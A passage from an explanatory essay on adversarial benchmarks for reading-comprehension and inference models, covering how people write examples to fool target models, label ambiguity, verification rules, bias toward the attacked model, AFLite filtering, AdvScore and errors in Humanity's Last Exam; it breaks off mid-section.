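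Their remedy was a second model, called a generative annotation assistant. The writer marks an answer in the passage, and the assistant suggests a question that the writer can accept, edit or discard. In some versions the assistant suggests the answer too. The researchers also tried different orders for the suggestions, putting first the most probable ones, those on which the target model was least certain, or those it had answered worst.

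The fastest version suggested both the question and the answer, starting with the questions that the target model had answered worst. The verified error rate rose to 9.46 percent, and the median time per verified error fell to 668 seconds, about a seventh of what writers needed without help. Suggesting only the question helped less, with error rates between 2.25 and 6.30 percent. In six of the nine versions that did this, writers took longer per question than without help, though they still needed less time per verified error.

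Much of this gain came from having the assistant, rather than the writer, search for questions that the target model handled badly. In one version, writers saw no target model and had no incentive to fool one, but the assistant offered them questions that the target model had answered badly. Of the examples they wrote, 4.02 percent were verified model errors, more than twice the rate for unassisted writers who were trying to fool the model. When writers have an assistant, the error rate therefore depends partly on how good the assistant is, and it can rise even if the target model gets no worse.

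Examples from the fastest version were better training data for some test questions and worse for others. A model trained on them had an F1 score of 30.3 percent on the questions written against RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, compared with 26.9 percent for a model trained on the same number of unassisted adversarial examples. On a collection of other question-answering datasets, the first model scored 55.2 percent and the second 58.8 percent.

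## When people and the model disagree, who is right?

When a writer gets the target model to choose a different label, the model isn't always wrong. The writer may have made a mistake, careful people may disagree about the label, or the scoring rule may have rejected a good answer. As models improve, these causes account for a larger share of disagreements.

### Four causes of a disagreement

Writers are looking for model errors. The model that did not treat a lamppost as stationary made one, since hardly anyone would defend its answer.

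People and the model can also disagree because the question writer made a mistake. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* describes a shared task in which three language specialists wrote 100 questions on Dynabench to fool a leading question-answering model. In two of their apparent successes, the specialists had marked the wrong stretch of text as the answer.

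Label variation is disagreement among careful people about the right label. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give the toy example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Clearer instructions could impose one answer, but the people who gave the other would not have been careless. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the person chose it for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. The paper cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between model responses, in which people disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

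The scoring rule can also create a disagreement by marking a good answer wrong. The specialists in the shared task asked for the "full location" of a TV show's plot, and their answer was a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean". The specialists counted this as a failure and attributed it to the model's tendency to give short answers, but plenty of readers would accept the answer.

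In that task, though, most of the word-overlap rule's errors were wrong answers counted as correct. One question asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the original film. All four words of the model's answer appear in the correct answer, so its F1 score was above 70 percent, and only 40 percent was needed to count as correct. Bartolo and colleagues had chosen that lenient threshold in *Beat the AI* so that "New York City" would pass when the expected answer was "New York".

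The specialists counted 10 such hidden errors among their 100 questions. Dynabench recorded 47 model failures, while the specialists counted 55. They judged their own questions before any independent check, so they may have overcounted. Still, an error rate based on word overlap can evidently be too low as well as too high.

### Why better models need better verification

An invented example shows why bad labels are more common among disagreements than in the full set of items. Suppose writers produce 10,000 items with two possible labels and mislabel 5 percent of them, or 500. A model that is right 80 percent of the time gets 1,900 of the 9,500 correctly labeled items wrong. It also gets 400 of the 500 mislabeled items right, so it disagrees with the writer on those too. Bad labels therefore account for 400 of the 2,300 disagreements, or 17 percent.

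Now suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time. Its real errors cause only 190 disagreements, while bad labels cause 490. Bad labels now account for 72 percent of the 680 disagreements, although the writers are exactly as careful as before.

In general, if writers mislabel a share e of the items and the model is right with probability a, the share of disagreements that come from bad labels is

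ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

This equals one half when 1 − a = e. Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the writers, the writers are wrong in most disagreements.

Verification can fix this if the bad labels are plain mistakes. Suppose two verifiers work independently, and each accepts a good label 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time. If both must accept a label, they accept about 154 of the better model's 190 real errors and about 5 of the 490 bad labels. The share of bad labels falls to 3 percent of the accepted cases.

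Checking by two verifiers works much less well if the bad labels belong to ambiguous items and each verifier accepts them half the time. About 122 bad labels then get through and make up 44 percent of the supposedly verified errors. For the weaker model, the share would be only 6 percent under the same conditions.

Other verification rules give different results for the better model:

| Rule for accepting an example | Share of bad labels, if plain mistakes | Share of bad labels, if ambiguous | Real errors kept, out of 190 |
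|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72% | 72% | 190 |
| At least one of three verifiers accepts | 41% | 69% | 190 |
| Two verifiers, with a third to break ties | 7% | 57% | 185 |
| Two verifiers, both accept | 3% | 44% | 154 |
| Five verifiers, all accept | under 1% | 12% | 112 |

Adversarial NLI used a tie-breaker, which in the invented example keeps about 31 more real errors but doubles the number of ambiguous items that get through. *Beat the AI* accepted a question if one of three people matched the writer's answer. That rule is stricter than the table suggests, because a person who has to find an answer in a passage will rarely choose the writer's wrong answer by chance. Requiring five verifiers to be unanimous would remove most of the ambiguous items but also discard two fifths of the real errors, each of which took somebody time to find.

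The example assumes that writers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's and that writers don't search for items the model gets wrong. Neither assumption holds in real data collection. The Adversarial NLI results still fit the pattern at first, because verifiers agreed with the writer on a smaller share of apparent model errors after RoBERTa replaced BERT, but that share didn't fall further in round 3. A checking procedure good enough for one target model may therefore be too weak for its successor, especially where the labels are debatable.

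### How often people disagree with each other

In *Beat the AI*, the share of questions that passed the human check fell from about 88 to 83 percent as the target model grew stronger. Harder questions and worse answer keys would both produce this decline, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledged the problem and accepted that their check would discard some valid questions. They didn't apply the check to the 10,000 training questions for each model, which presumably contain a similar share of questions that nobody but the writer could answer as intended.

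For Adversarial NLI, one estimate suggests that few label problems remain after verification. Nie and colleagues had an expert review 500 verified development examples from each round, and the expert flagged only 3 to 4 percent as ambiguous or having a debatable label. That figure may be too low, because the expert was also working out what kind of reasoning each example required, presumably with the recorded label in view, and it is easier to accept a label than to arrive at it independently.

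The verifiers' votes suggest more disagreement. On the development and test examples, verifiers chose the writer's label 86.1 percent of the time in round 1 and 83.9 percent in round 3, close to the 85.8 percent in SNLI. But all these examples had passed verification, so the dissenting votes must come from examples that needed a third verifier. If the percentages refer to the first two votes, one of the two verifiers disagreed with the writer on about 28 percent of examples in round 1 and 32 percent in round 3. Nie and colleagues also published Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which implies the same shares.

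Verifiers also make mistakes, so a dissenting vote doesn't necessarily mean that an example is ambiguous. One context in round 1 describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian politician whose younger brother was a novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother "who was a novelist and a politician". The label is neutral because the passage doesn't state whether the brother was a politician. One verifier chose entailment, which was also the model's prediction, probably because they misread the passage. The true share of ambiguous examples is probably between the expert's 3 percent and the roughly 30 percent that received a dissenting vote.

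Larger groups give a better idea of how much disagreement is real. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 judgments on each of 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets. Raters moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If their ratings differed only because they placed the slider imprecisely, the ratings should have formed a single cluster around the right answer. The researchers fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted held-out ratings.

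Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs. Most had a single cluster of ratings, but about 20 percent had a substantial second one. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something has to be forceful. The second cluster also helped to predict the held-back ratings, so carelessness probably didn't cause it.

In a further experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they had more context, which suggests that missing context doesn't explain the disagreement. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. However, longer texts are also more tiring to judge, and the evidence for separate clusters didn't grow significantly between sentences and paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski called the result exploratory. If the result holds, the long passages in Adversarial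 NLI may have made the labels easier to dispute as well as making the examples harder for models.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 development examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose examples on which only three of the original five labels had matched the majority. People had to pass a test of easy examples before they could start labeling, and about 40 percent failed it. The researchers also mixed more easy examples into the task to catch anyone who stopped paying attention.

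The new majority differed from the old one on 25 percent of the SNLI examples and 32 percent of the MultiNLI examples. The examples whose majority changed make up 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full development sets, so the "5 percent mislabeled" in the invented example is realistic. Some were plain mistakes by the original majority. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original workers chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In other cases, more labels didn't settle the answer. In one example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Of the new workers, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

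These two examples also differ in what people are uncertain about. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to interpret the sentences. Readers of the headphones caption know what it means but not what the woman is hearing, and finding that out would settle the question. Readers of the parachute caption may instead disagree about whether gliding counts as falling to safety, which no fact about the jump would settle.

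Models made most of their shared mistakes on the contested examples. Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted the examples by how much people agreed and tested models of the BERT and RoBERTa generation. Accuracy fell from about 90 percent where people agreed most to about 50 percent where they agreed least. Collecting a model's failures therefore yields a disproportionate number of contested examples, even with adversarial filtering, in which nobody is trying to fool the model.

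Later models show the same tendency. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) inspected 40 MultiNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest openly available models, had got wrong according to the dataset's labels. They found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one example, a speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign "the best". The dataset's label is neutral. The model chose entailment, as did 66 of 100 people, and was marked wrong.

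The examples that Madaan and colleagues printed come from ChaosNLI, which contains only contested items. If all 40 examples came from there, it is less surprising that they were all ambiguous. The model also disagreed with the majority on about three in ten examples in the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI. Its accuracy there rose from 64.0 to 69.7 percent when the researchers replaced the old labels with the majority label from 100 annotators.

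Two or three verifiers are too few to tell a contested example from a clear one. With the parachute example, the tie-breaking rule would approve either label half the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used ChaosNLI to study how many people need to label each training example. With about 10 labels per example, the model's probabilities came close to the spread of human labels. It needed 20 to 50 to get close to its best performance at identifying which examples people disagree about. Kohli expected the exact numbers to vary with the task, but they are far above the two or three votes per example that adversarial benchmarks usually collect.

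Asking people for their reasons may be a cheaper way to separate slips from variation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset for which four people labeled 500 contested MultiNLI examples and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations blind. If the person who chose a label no longer finds their own explanation convincing, the label was probably a slip. If people who chose a different label find the explanation convincing, the disagreement is more likely to be variation. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can write and check such explanations instead of people.

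The explanations have to come from the people who chose the labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that an earlier set of explanations for SNLI was added later by people who had not chosen the labels. Adversarial NLI includes the writers' explanations of why the model might have failed, but no comparable record of why a verifier disagreed.

### Could a careful person score zero?

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that absolute scores on adversarial test sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". BERT scored zero in round 1 of Adversarial NLI because of the way the test was built, and Bowman argued that the same could happen to a person. Many disagreements about labels are matters of judgment, so even a perfectly careful and qualified person will sometimes differ from the majority. That person would score zero on a test made up of only those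 cases.

Having other people confirm each label doesn't prevent this. Suppose a careful reader differs from the majority on 5 percent of 10,000 examples. On each of those 500 examples, most verifiers will agree with the majority, so most of the 500 will pass verification. The reader still scores zero on the verified test. The person who thinks a burrito is a sandwich would fail a burrito question under any verification rule that relies on votes.

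Verification does rule out a test on which people in general score zero, because under the tie-breaking rule at least two people have chosen the recorded label for every test example. A new reader will usually do much better than zero, though not necessarily close to 100 percent. In the invented example with the better model, two verifiers and ambiguous bad labels, a new reader who judged like the verifiers would agree with about 72 percent of the recorded labels, while a model that always gave the right answer would score only 56 percent.

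Bowman's argument is therefore sound, but it applies to the percentage, not to individual examples. If verifiers reliably confirm that the model was wrong about the lamppost, the model has a real weakness, however the example was chosen. The percentage can't show how common such weaknesses are, and Bowman found that papers citing Adversarial NLI often ignored this. One concluded from the benchmark's results that language models disregard negation, without mentioning that writers had selected examples that fooled a model.

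### When the model outdoes its labelers

All these checks assume that most people can recognize the right answer. For everyday language this is close to true by definition, because what a sentence means depends on how people understand it. A model can still outscore every individual. Bowman and Dahl's explanation is that people report their own judgment, while the model learns from the training data which label most people choose. It can therefore predict the majority label more accurately than any individual without understanding the sentences better.

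In a technical subject, the people can be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a computer could check. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, at first seemed to have failed several of them. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in some of the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these solutions, Astra's answers to those problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

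Only one model failure remained, so the experts must have made more errors than the model. The invented example predicts this for a model that makes fewer mistakes than the people who write the answers. It happened even though nobody was trying to fool the model, and Chandra and colleagues had deliberately kept problems that models could solve. Selecting problems that models fail would make wrong answers more common in the test set. Auditors have found such errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions chosen because leading models had failed them.

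A vote among verifiers would have been a poor way to find these errors. Two independent solutions to all 50 problems could have taken up to 100 days of experts' time, and a second expert might have made the same subtle mistake. Checking the disputed solutions took much less time. The experts could also trace where a calculation went wrong, whereas the two sides in a dispute about burritos have nothing comparable to check. But nobody has the same reason to recheck an answer on which the expert and the model agree, so if both made the same mistake, it stays in the answer key. A shared mistake is less likely when the answer is a long decimal number than when it is a choice between two labels.

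Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number could be correct. They changed their answer key to accept the conventions the models had used, because a key with only one answer would have marked good solutions wrong.

Even Astra's one remaining failure is somewhat debatable. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no model solved it. The problem's author started from the equation and so knew something the solver had to guess. Chandra and colleagues conceded that the intended solution plays on the wording of the question, but kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise data.

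## Are the examples hard for every model, or only for the one attacked?

A test made of one model's verified errors compares models fairly only if its examples are hard for models in general. If the examples exploit quirks of the target model, other models will score higher without being better at the task. Models share many weaknesses, but a target model still tends to do worse on a test built from its own errors than its ability warrants.

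### Retraining the target

One way to check is to retrain the attacked model and test the new copies on the same questions. For *Beat the AI*, people wrote separate sets of questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The sets were built so that each model got no answers exactly right on its own set. Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training examples. On the development questions, the new copies gave exactly the right answer an average of 10.7 percent of the time for BiDAF, 15.7 percent for RoBERTa and 19.7 percent for BERT.

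The new copies were no better than the originals, so part of the difficulty came from chance effects in a single training run. For BERT, that part is fairly large. A randomly chosen person matched the writer's answer exactly on 59.2 percent of the same questions, and the new copies of BERT got a third of the way to that score. One would expect this if writers stop at the first error they find, close to the point where the model's answer changes.

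Still, most of the questions fooled the new copies too, and many fooled other kinds of model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the test questions for models trained only on SQuAD, averaged over ten training runs:

| Model tested | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
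| BERT | 74.8 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.2 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 16.1 |

The questions written against RoBERTa were almost as hard for BERT as for new copies of RoBERTa. RoBERTa beat BERT by 7 points on the questions written against BERT, although BERT did slightly better on ordinary questions, so being the target seems to have lowered BERT's score. BERT scored only 18.9 percent on these questions in the retraining test, however, so a difference of a few points may come from details of the training. The questions written against BiDAF were much easier for the two stronger models. Difficulty carried over well to models weaker than the target or about as strong, but much less well to stronger ones.

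### Errors that models share

Rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI provide better evidence of shared weaknesses, because each example only had to fool one RoBERTa version, picked at random from several. If there were five versions with unrelated errors, each would fail the fifth of the test set that had fooled it and get most of the rest right, scoring 70 percent or more. The actual scores were 19.3 percent in round 2 and 20.4 percent in round 3, well below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole model class.

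It was right to limit the claim to a class of models, since the versions shared an architecture and training data. BERT, trained on nearly the same inference data, scored 32.6 percent on round 2 and 33.4 percent on round 3. That was 13 points better than RoBERTa on both rounds, although RoBERTa was 4 to 5 points better on MultiNLI. But BERT's scores are about what guessing would produce. The examples were too hard for both models, and RoBERTa scored lower because writers had selected the cases in which it preferred a wrong label.

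Most of this handicap disappeared once the models had trained on all three rounds, and RoBERTa then scored about the same as BERT on rounds 2 and 3. Kiela and colleagues concluded from the similar results across models that dependence on the target was not necessarily a big problem yet. XLNet's scores show a hint of this dependence, though. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points on round 1, where the target was BERT, but trailed it by 2 and 4 points on the rounds where RoBERTa itself was the target, although either of those two deficits could be luck.

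Later language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more often with more accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed, although they had no publicly known connection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

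However, these figures only describe which wrong answers two models give when both fail. For an adversarial test, it matters more how often a second model fails on the questions the first one missed. The Colombian results allow a rough estimate, because the best single model missed 9.5 percent of the questions and all 15 models failed together on only 1.6 percent. In a test made up of the best model's errors, at least one other model would therefore answer about five in six questions correctly, though some of those answers would presumably be lucky guesses.

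### Different errors or fewer errors

Bowman and Dahl argued that this makes adversarial tests a poor way to compare models. A new model can rank first by making fewer errors than the target or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out examples that the target gets right and the new model gets wrong.

Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 items, and no item defeats both. Researchers then build a test from A's errors. A scores 0 percent on it and B scores 100 percent, although both are right 90 percent of the time. If they share 60 errors, B scores 40 percent, which still looks like a large improvement on A. In general,

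B's score = 1 − (errors that B shares with A) / (all of A's errors).

The formula doesn't include B's total number of errors. If a third model, C, misses 300 of the 1,000 items and its errors are unrelated to A's, it misses about 30 of the 100 items in the test and scores about 70 percent. C would then rank far above the B that scored 40 percent, despite making three times as many mistakes on the full 1,000 items.

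Bowman and Dahl pointed out that developers could exploit this by training a new model on text the target had never seen, so that its mistakes would be less likely to match the target's. The same thing could happen by accident, because a team that tries twenty designs and keeps the one that scores highest on the target's errors will tend to choose one unlike the target.

Bowman and Dahl also objected that the selection leaves out skills the target has already mastered. If the target never gets a date wrong, the test will contain no questions about dates, and a new model that cannot work out someone's age from a birth year will lose no points for it. They called this "mode-seeking", meaning that the test concentrates on the target's failures instead of covering the whole task. The problem should get worse as targets improve, because a better model fails on a smaller part of the task.

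Both objections matter when researchers use model A's errors to rank other models, but they matter little to someone who wants to repair A, because A's errors are the right examples to study.

### Filtering with eighteen models

To measure how much the choice of target model distorts a ranking, researchers would ideally compare many test sets that differ only in their target. Paying people to write them would cost too much, but adversarial filtering can produce them from existing data. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with 18 models and the filtering algorithm AFLite.

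AFLite starts by training a model on a small part of the data and using it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, which represents what the model has extracted from the text. It then splits the examples at random, trains a simple classifier on one part and has it predict the labels of the rest. After many random splits, each example has a predictability score:

predictability = correct predictions for the example / all predictions for the example.

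Suppose 64 classifiers predicted an example's label and 60 were right. The example's score is 60/64, or about 0.94, so its label must be easy to predict from the model's numbers. AFLite removes the highest-scoring examples above a threshold, up to a fixed number. It repeats this process on the remaining examples until too few exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Phang and colleagues wanted to filter only the evaluation data, so they changed the procedure slightly. They trained the simple classifiers only on training examples, then dropped every evaluation example above the threshold at once, with no limit on how many could be dropped. For most of the models, the first pass removed more than half of the evaluation examples.

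The researchers used SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The 18 models ranged from a tiny relative of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, then among the strongest models for these tasks. The researchers filtered each dataset once with each model, then tested separately trained versions of all 18 on the resulting test set. When a model was tested on a set filtered with that same model, the two versions shared only their pretrained starting point, so a low score was not guaranteed.

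Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filters made them harder still. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MultiNLI set, but none exceeded 45 percent after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. The effect was smaller on the two common-sense tests. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger, perhaps because a strong filter removed examples that were difficult only for weak models.

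Strong filters badly scrambled the ranking of models on SNLI and MultiNLI, but on the common-sense tests better models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues suggested that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scrambling may be ordinary noise among models that are all close to guessing. Noise probably explains much of it, because after the strongest filtering all the MultiNLI scores lay between about 35 and 45 percent. Even on the full set, the six best models were within 1.2 points of each other, so small changes in their scores could reorder them.

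When a model took a test filtered with itself, it almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and no model rose. The weakest models were already ranked too low to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern, because random changes would have moved some models up. This is the clearest evidence that a test built against one model is unfair to that model and to closely related models.

The filters also tended to keep examples that people label differently. SNLI and MultiNLI include labels from five individual workers, and the stronger the filter, the less the workers had agreed on the examples that remained. Workers had largely agreed on the examples removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. A ranking based on the remaining examples therefore depends heavily on disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggested collecting more labels for such examples and scoring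 models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

Their results on human-written examples were similar. They trained the models on ordinary inference data and tested them on the development sets of Adversarial NLI. About half the models scored no better than chance on round 1, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa-Large, the model attacked in those rounds, scored well below chance. On the questions from *Beat the AI*, scores were lower when the questions had been written against a stronger model, but better models still tended to score higher.

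This is much weaker evidence than the filtering experiment. Human writers had targeted only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, and neither was among the strongest. Different people also wrote the examples in each set, often about different passages, so the target model was not the only difference between the sets. And when most models score near chance, their ranking means little. Phang and colleagues said they could not draw strong conclusions from these sets. They also left out GPT-3 and other models that generate text.

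Filtering questions against one model can leave clues that a stronger model can use. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, which is the multiple-choice version of the hypothesis-only test. Haiku saw each set of options in eight random orders, and Ovcharov rejected any item that it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the question, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5 percent on the same test.

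Nearly all models could exploit a weakness in the rejected items, with eleven of twelve scoring between 52 and 79 percent without seeing the question. But Haiku's filter did not catch every weakness that a better model could exploit. After correcting for models' tendency to favor certain positions, such as option A, Ovcharov found that four of the 18 models outside the filtering still did clearly better than chance on the accepted items. The other 14 gained at most about 3 points. A test can therefore seem free of such weaknesses for years, until a more capable model exploits them.

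### Mixed targets and ordinary data

Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They proposed targeting many architectures, rather than the two used in Dynabench's fourth inference round, and training each from several random starting points. Bartolo and colleagues had drawn the same lesson from their retraining test.

Drawing a test from the errors of several target models can make the comparison fair between those models, but still favor a model that wasn't a target. Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 items and share 60 errors, and half of the test is drawn from A's errors and half from B's. Each model fails everything in the half drawn from its own errors and 60 percent of the other half, so both score 20 percent, which is fair because they are equally good. A third model, D, also misses 100 of the 1,000 items and shares 60 errors with each of the other two. D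 scores 40 percent, 20 points more than A and B, although its ability is the same.

Most benchmark users want to evaluate new models, but Kiela and colleagues admitted that they couldn't account for future ones. They hoped that a group of good models would be a reasonable approximation. That is plausible if the next model resembles the current ones, but less so if it is much stronger. Phang and colleagues added that a mixed group of filters would cost more to run and would still favor examples that people disagree about, because all their filters did.

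Kiela and colleagues also recommended scoring models on every round so far and on any good static test, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds. Old rounds would show whether a model had lost a skill that an earlier target lacked, but no round would have tested skills that even the first target had. Only ordinary data cover those skills, and only ordinary data show that A, B and D are equally accurate. This recommendation largely answers Bowman and Dahl's objection, but it relies again on the static tests that dynamic benchmarks were supposed to improve on.

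Bowman and Dahl preferred to have people try to fool each of several systems, and to compare how hard each one is to fool. Every model then faces an attack on its own weaknesses, so it gains no advantage from being different from an earlier target. In the example, A, B and D would be about equally hard to fool. A later experiment by Bartolo and his co-workers, which randomly assigned writers to four versions of RoBERTa, was a small contest of this kind. But each new model needs a new group of writers, whereas a fixed set of examples can be reused with almost no extra work. Bowman and Dahl imagined holding such contests periodically and using ordinary benchmarks in between.

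### Measuring the gap between people and models

Researchers can also check afterward whether a set of examples is harder for models in general than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for this, called AdvScore, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* It uses item response theory, which designers of school and aptitude tests use to jointly estimate the difficulty of questions and the skill of test-takers.

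The probability that a person or model i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here βᵢ is the skill of respondent i, and θⱼ is the difficulty of question j. The question's discrimination, γⱼ, is how strongly success depends on skill. When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 percent.

The core of AdvScore is a margin μ, the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average for one's own group. Suppose the person's skill is 1, the model's is 0 and the question's difficulty is 0.5. If the question's discrimination is 2, the person succeeds 73 percent of the time and the model 27 percent, so the margin is 0.46. A vague question that people and models answer largely by luck might have a discrimination of 0.2, which would reduce the margin to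 0.05.

The full score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The bonus κ, which equals 1 − e^(−γ) when γ is positive, lies between 0 and 1 and rewards questions that separate strong from weak answerers. The discount δ is the spread in the most skilled people's estimated chances of answering correctly. Sung and colleagues meant it to penalize ambiguous questions, but it may not do that well. If a question is so ambiguous that γ is close to zero, the formula gives every expert about a 50 percent chance, so there is little spread and almost no discount. The question still gets a low score, but only because its margin is small.

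Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from people and ten models. Their own trivia collection, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored 0.13. FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21. The negative scores mean that the skilled models did better than the skilled people on those two datasets.

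AdvQA is also evidence that questions written against weaker models can stay hard for stronger ones. Its question writers worked in 2023 with an interface based on small systems such as DistilBERT and T5, but people still had an average margin of 0.17 over ten models that included GPT-4 and Llama 3. The writers were experienced in trivia, and editors removed questions that seemed ambiguous or unnatural. That experience and editing may matter as much as the choice of target model.

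An AdvScore depends on which people answer the questions. One Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film. GPT-4 named James Cameron, and one of the crowdworkers answered "No idea". Film enthusiasts would have produced a different margin between people and models. Comparisons between datasets are therefore rough, especially because AdvQA's human answers came partly from expert trivia teams, while Bamboogle's came only from crowdworkers. The score also depends on which models are included, and adding newer ones lowered the scores over the years. Sung and colleagues acknowledged that the need for expert answers makes the measure hard to use. But it compares people with many models, so it doesn't rely on one model's failures to measure difficulty for all of them.

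### Low scores read as low ability

Many researchers nevertheless treated scores on adversarial tests as direct measures of what models can do. Bowman found instances of this in papers that cited Adversarial NLI. One paper cited it as showing that numerical reasoning and inferences about word meaning are difficult for models, without mentioning how the examples had been selected. Another used the target models' scores to argue that models like BERT may fail catastrophically in adversarial settings, but any model that makes mistakes will fail on a test made up of those mistakes. A well-known critique of large language models described a form of adversarial data collection as a careful removal of misleading cues from test data, and cited the low scores that followed as evidence that the models understood nothing.

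Bowman thought AFLite avoided the worst of this problem because it filters with many weak classifiers, which doesn't force any model to score zero. It can still lower scores by an arbitrary amount unrelated to the skill being tested. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

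By this rule, a low score is more informative when the model was not a target. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI when it had only a few examples to learn from, and Kiela and colleagues cited this as evidence that models were far from human performance. The test examples had not been chosen to fool GPT-3, so the way they were collected didn't guarantee its low score. The result suggested that GPT-3 shared weaknesses with RoBERTa, but it didn't measure how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary inferences.

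The same problem arose with a more recent benchmark, introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), which excluded proposed questions that leading models could answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* described leading models' low accuracy on the final 2,500 questions as highlighting "a significant gap" between models and human experts. There may well have been such a gap, but the scores of models used to select the questions can't show how large it was.

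Some of the apparent gap came from faulty questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and repaired the benchmark, after which eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in six physics benchmarks, where experts found wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. The published scores had substantially understated how well the models could solve well-posed problems.

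## Could one search for disagreement between models and let people settle it?

A test built from one model's errors is unfair to that model, and finding those errors takes writers a lot of time. An alternative is to run two models on a large pool of unlabeled inputs, pick out the ones they answer differently, and ask people to label only those. If each input has only one right answer, at least one model must be wrong on every input selected. This way of selecting inputs treats both models the same.

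### How many labels this saves

Suppose two models each get 90 percent of 10,000 unlabeled items right, on a task with two possible labels. Each makes 1,000 errors, so they disagree on at most 2,000 items. On the other 8,000 they give the same answer, and a human label couldn't tell them apart. People can therefore label 2,000 items instead of 10,000. If the models share errors, people have even less to label, but they also see fewer of the errors:

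| Errors that both models make | Items on which they disagree | Share of each model's errors that people see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 300 | 1,400 | 70% |
| 600 | 800 | 40% |
| 900 | 200 | 10% |

Labeling all the disagreements gives the exact difference in accuracy between models A and B:

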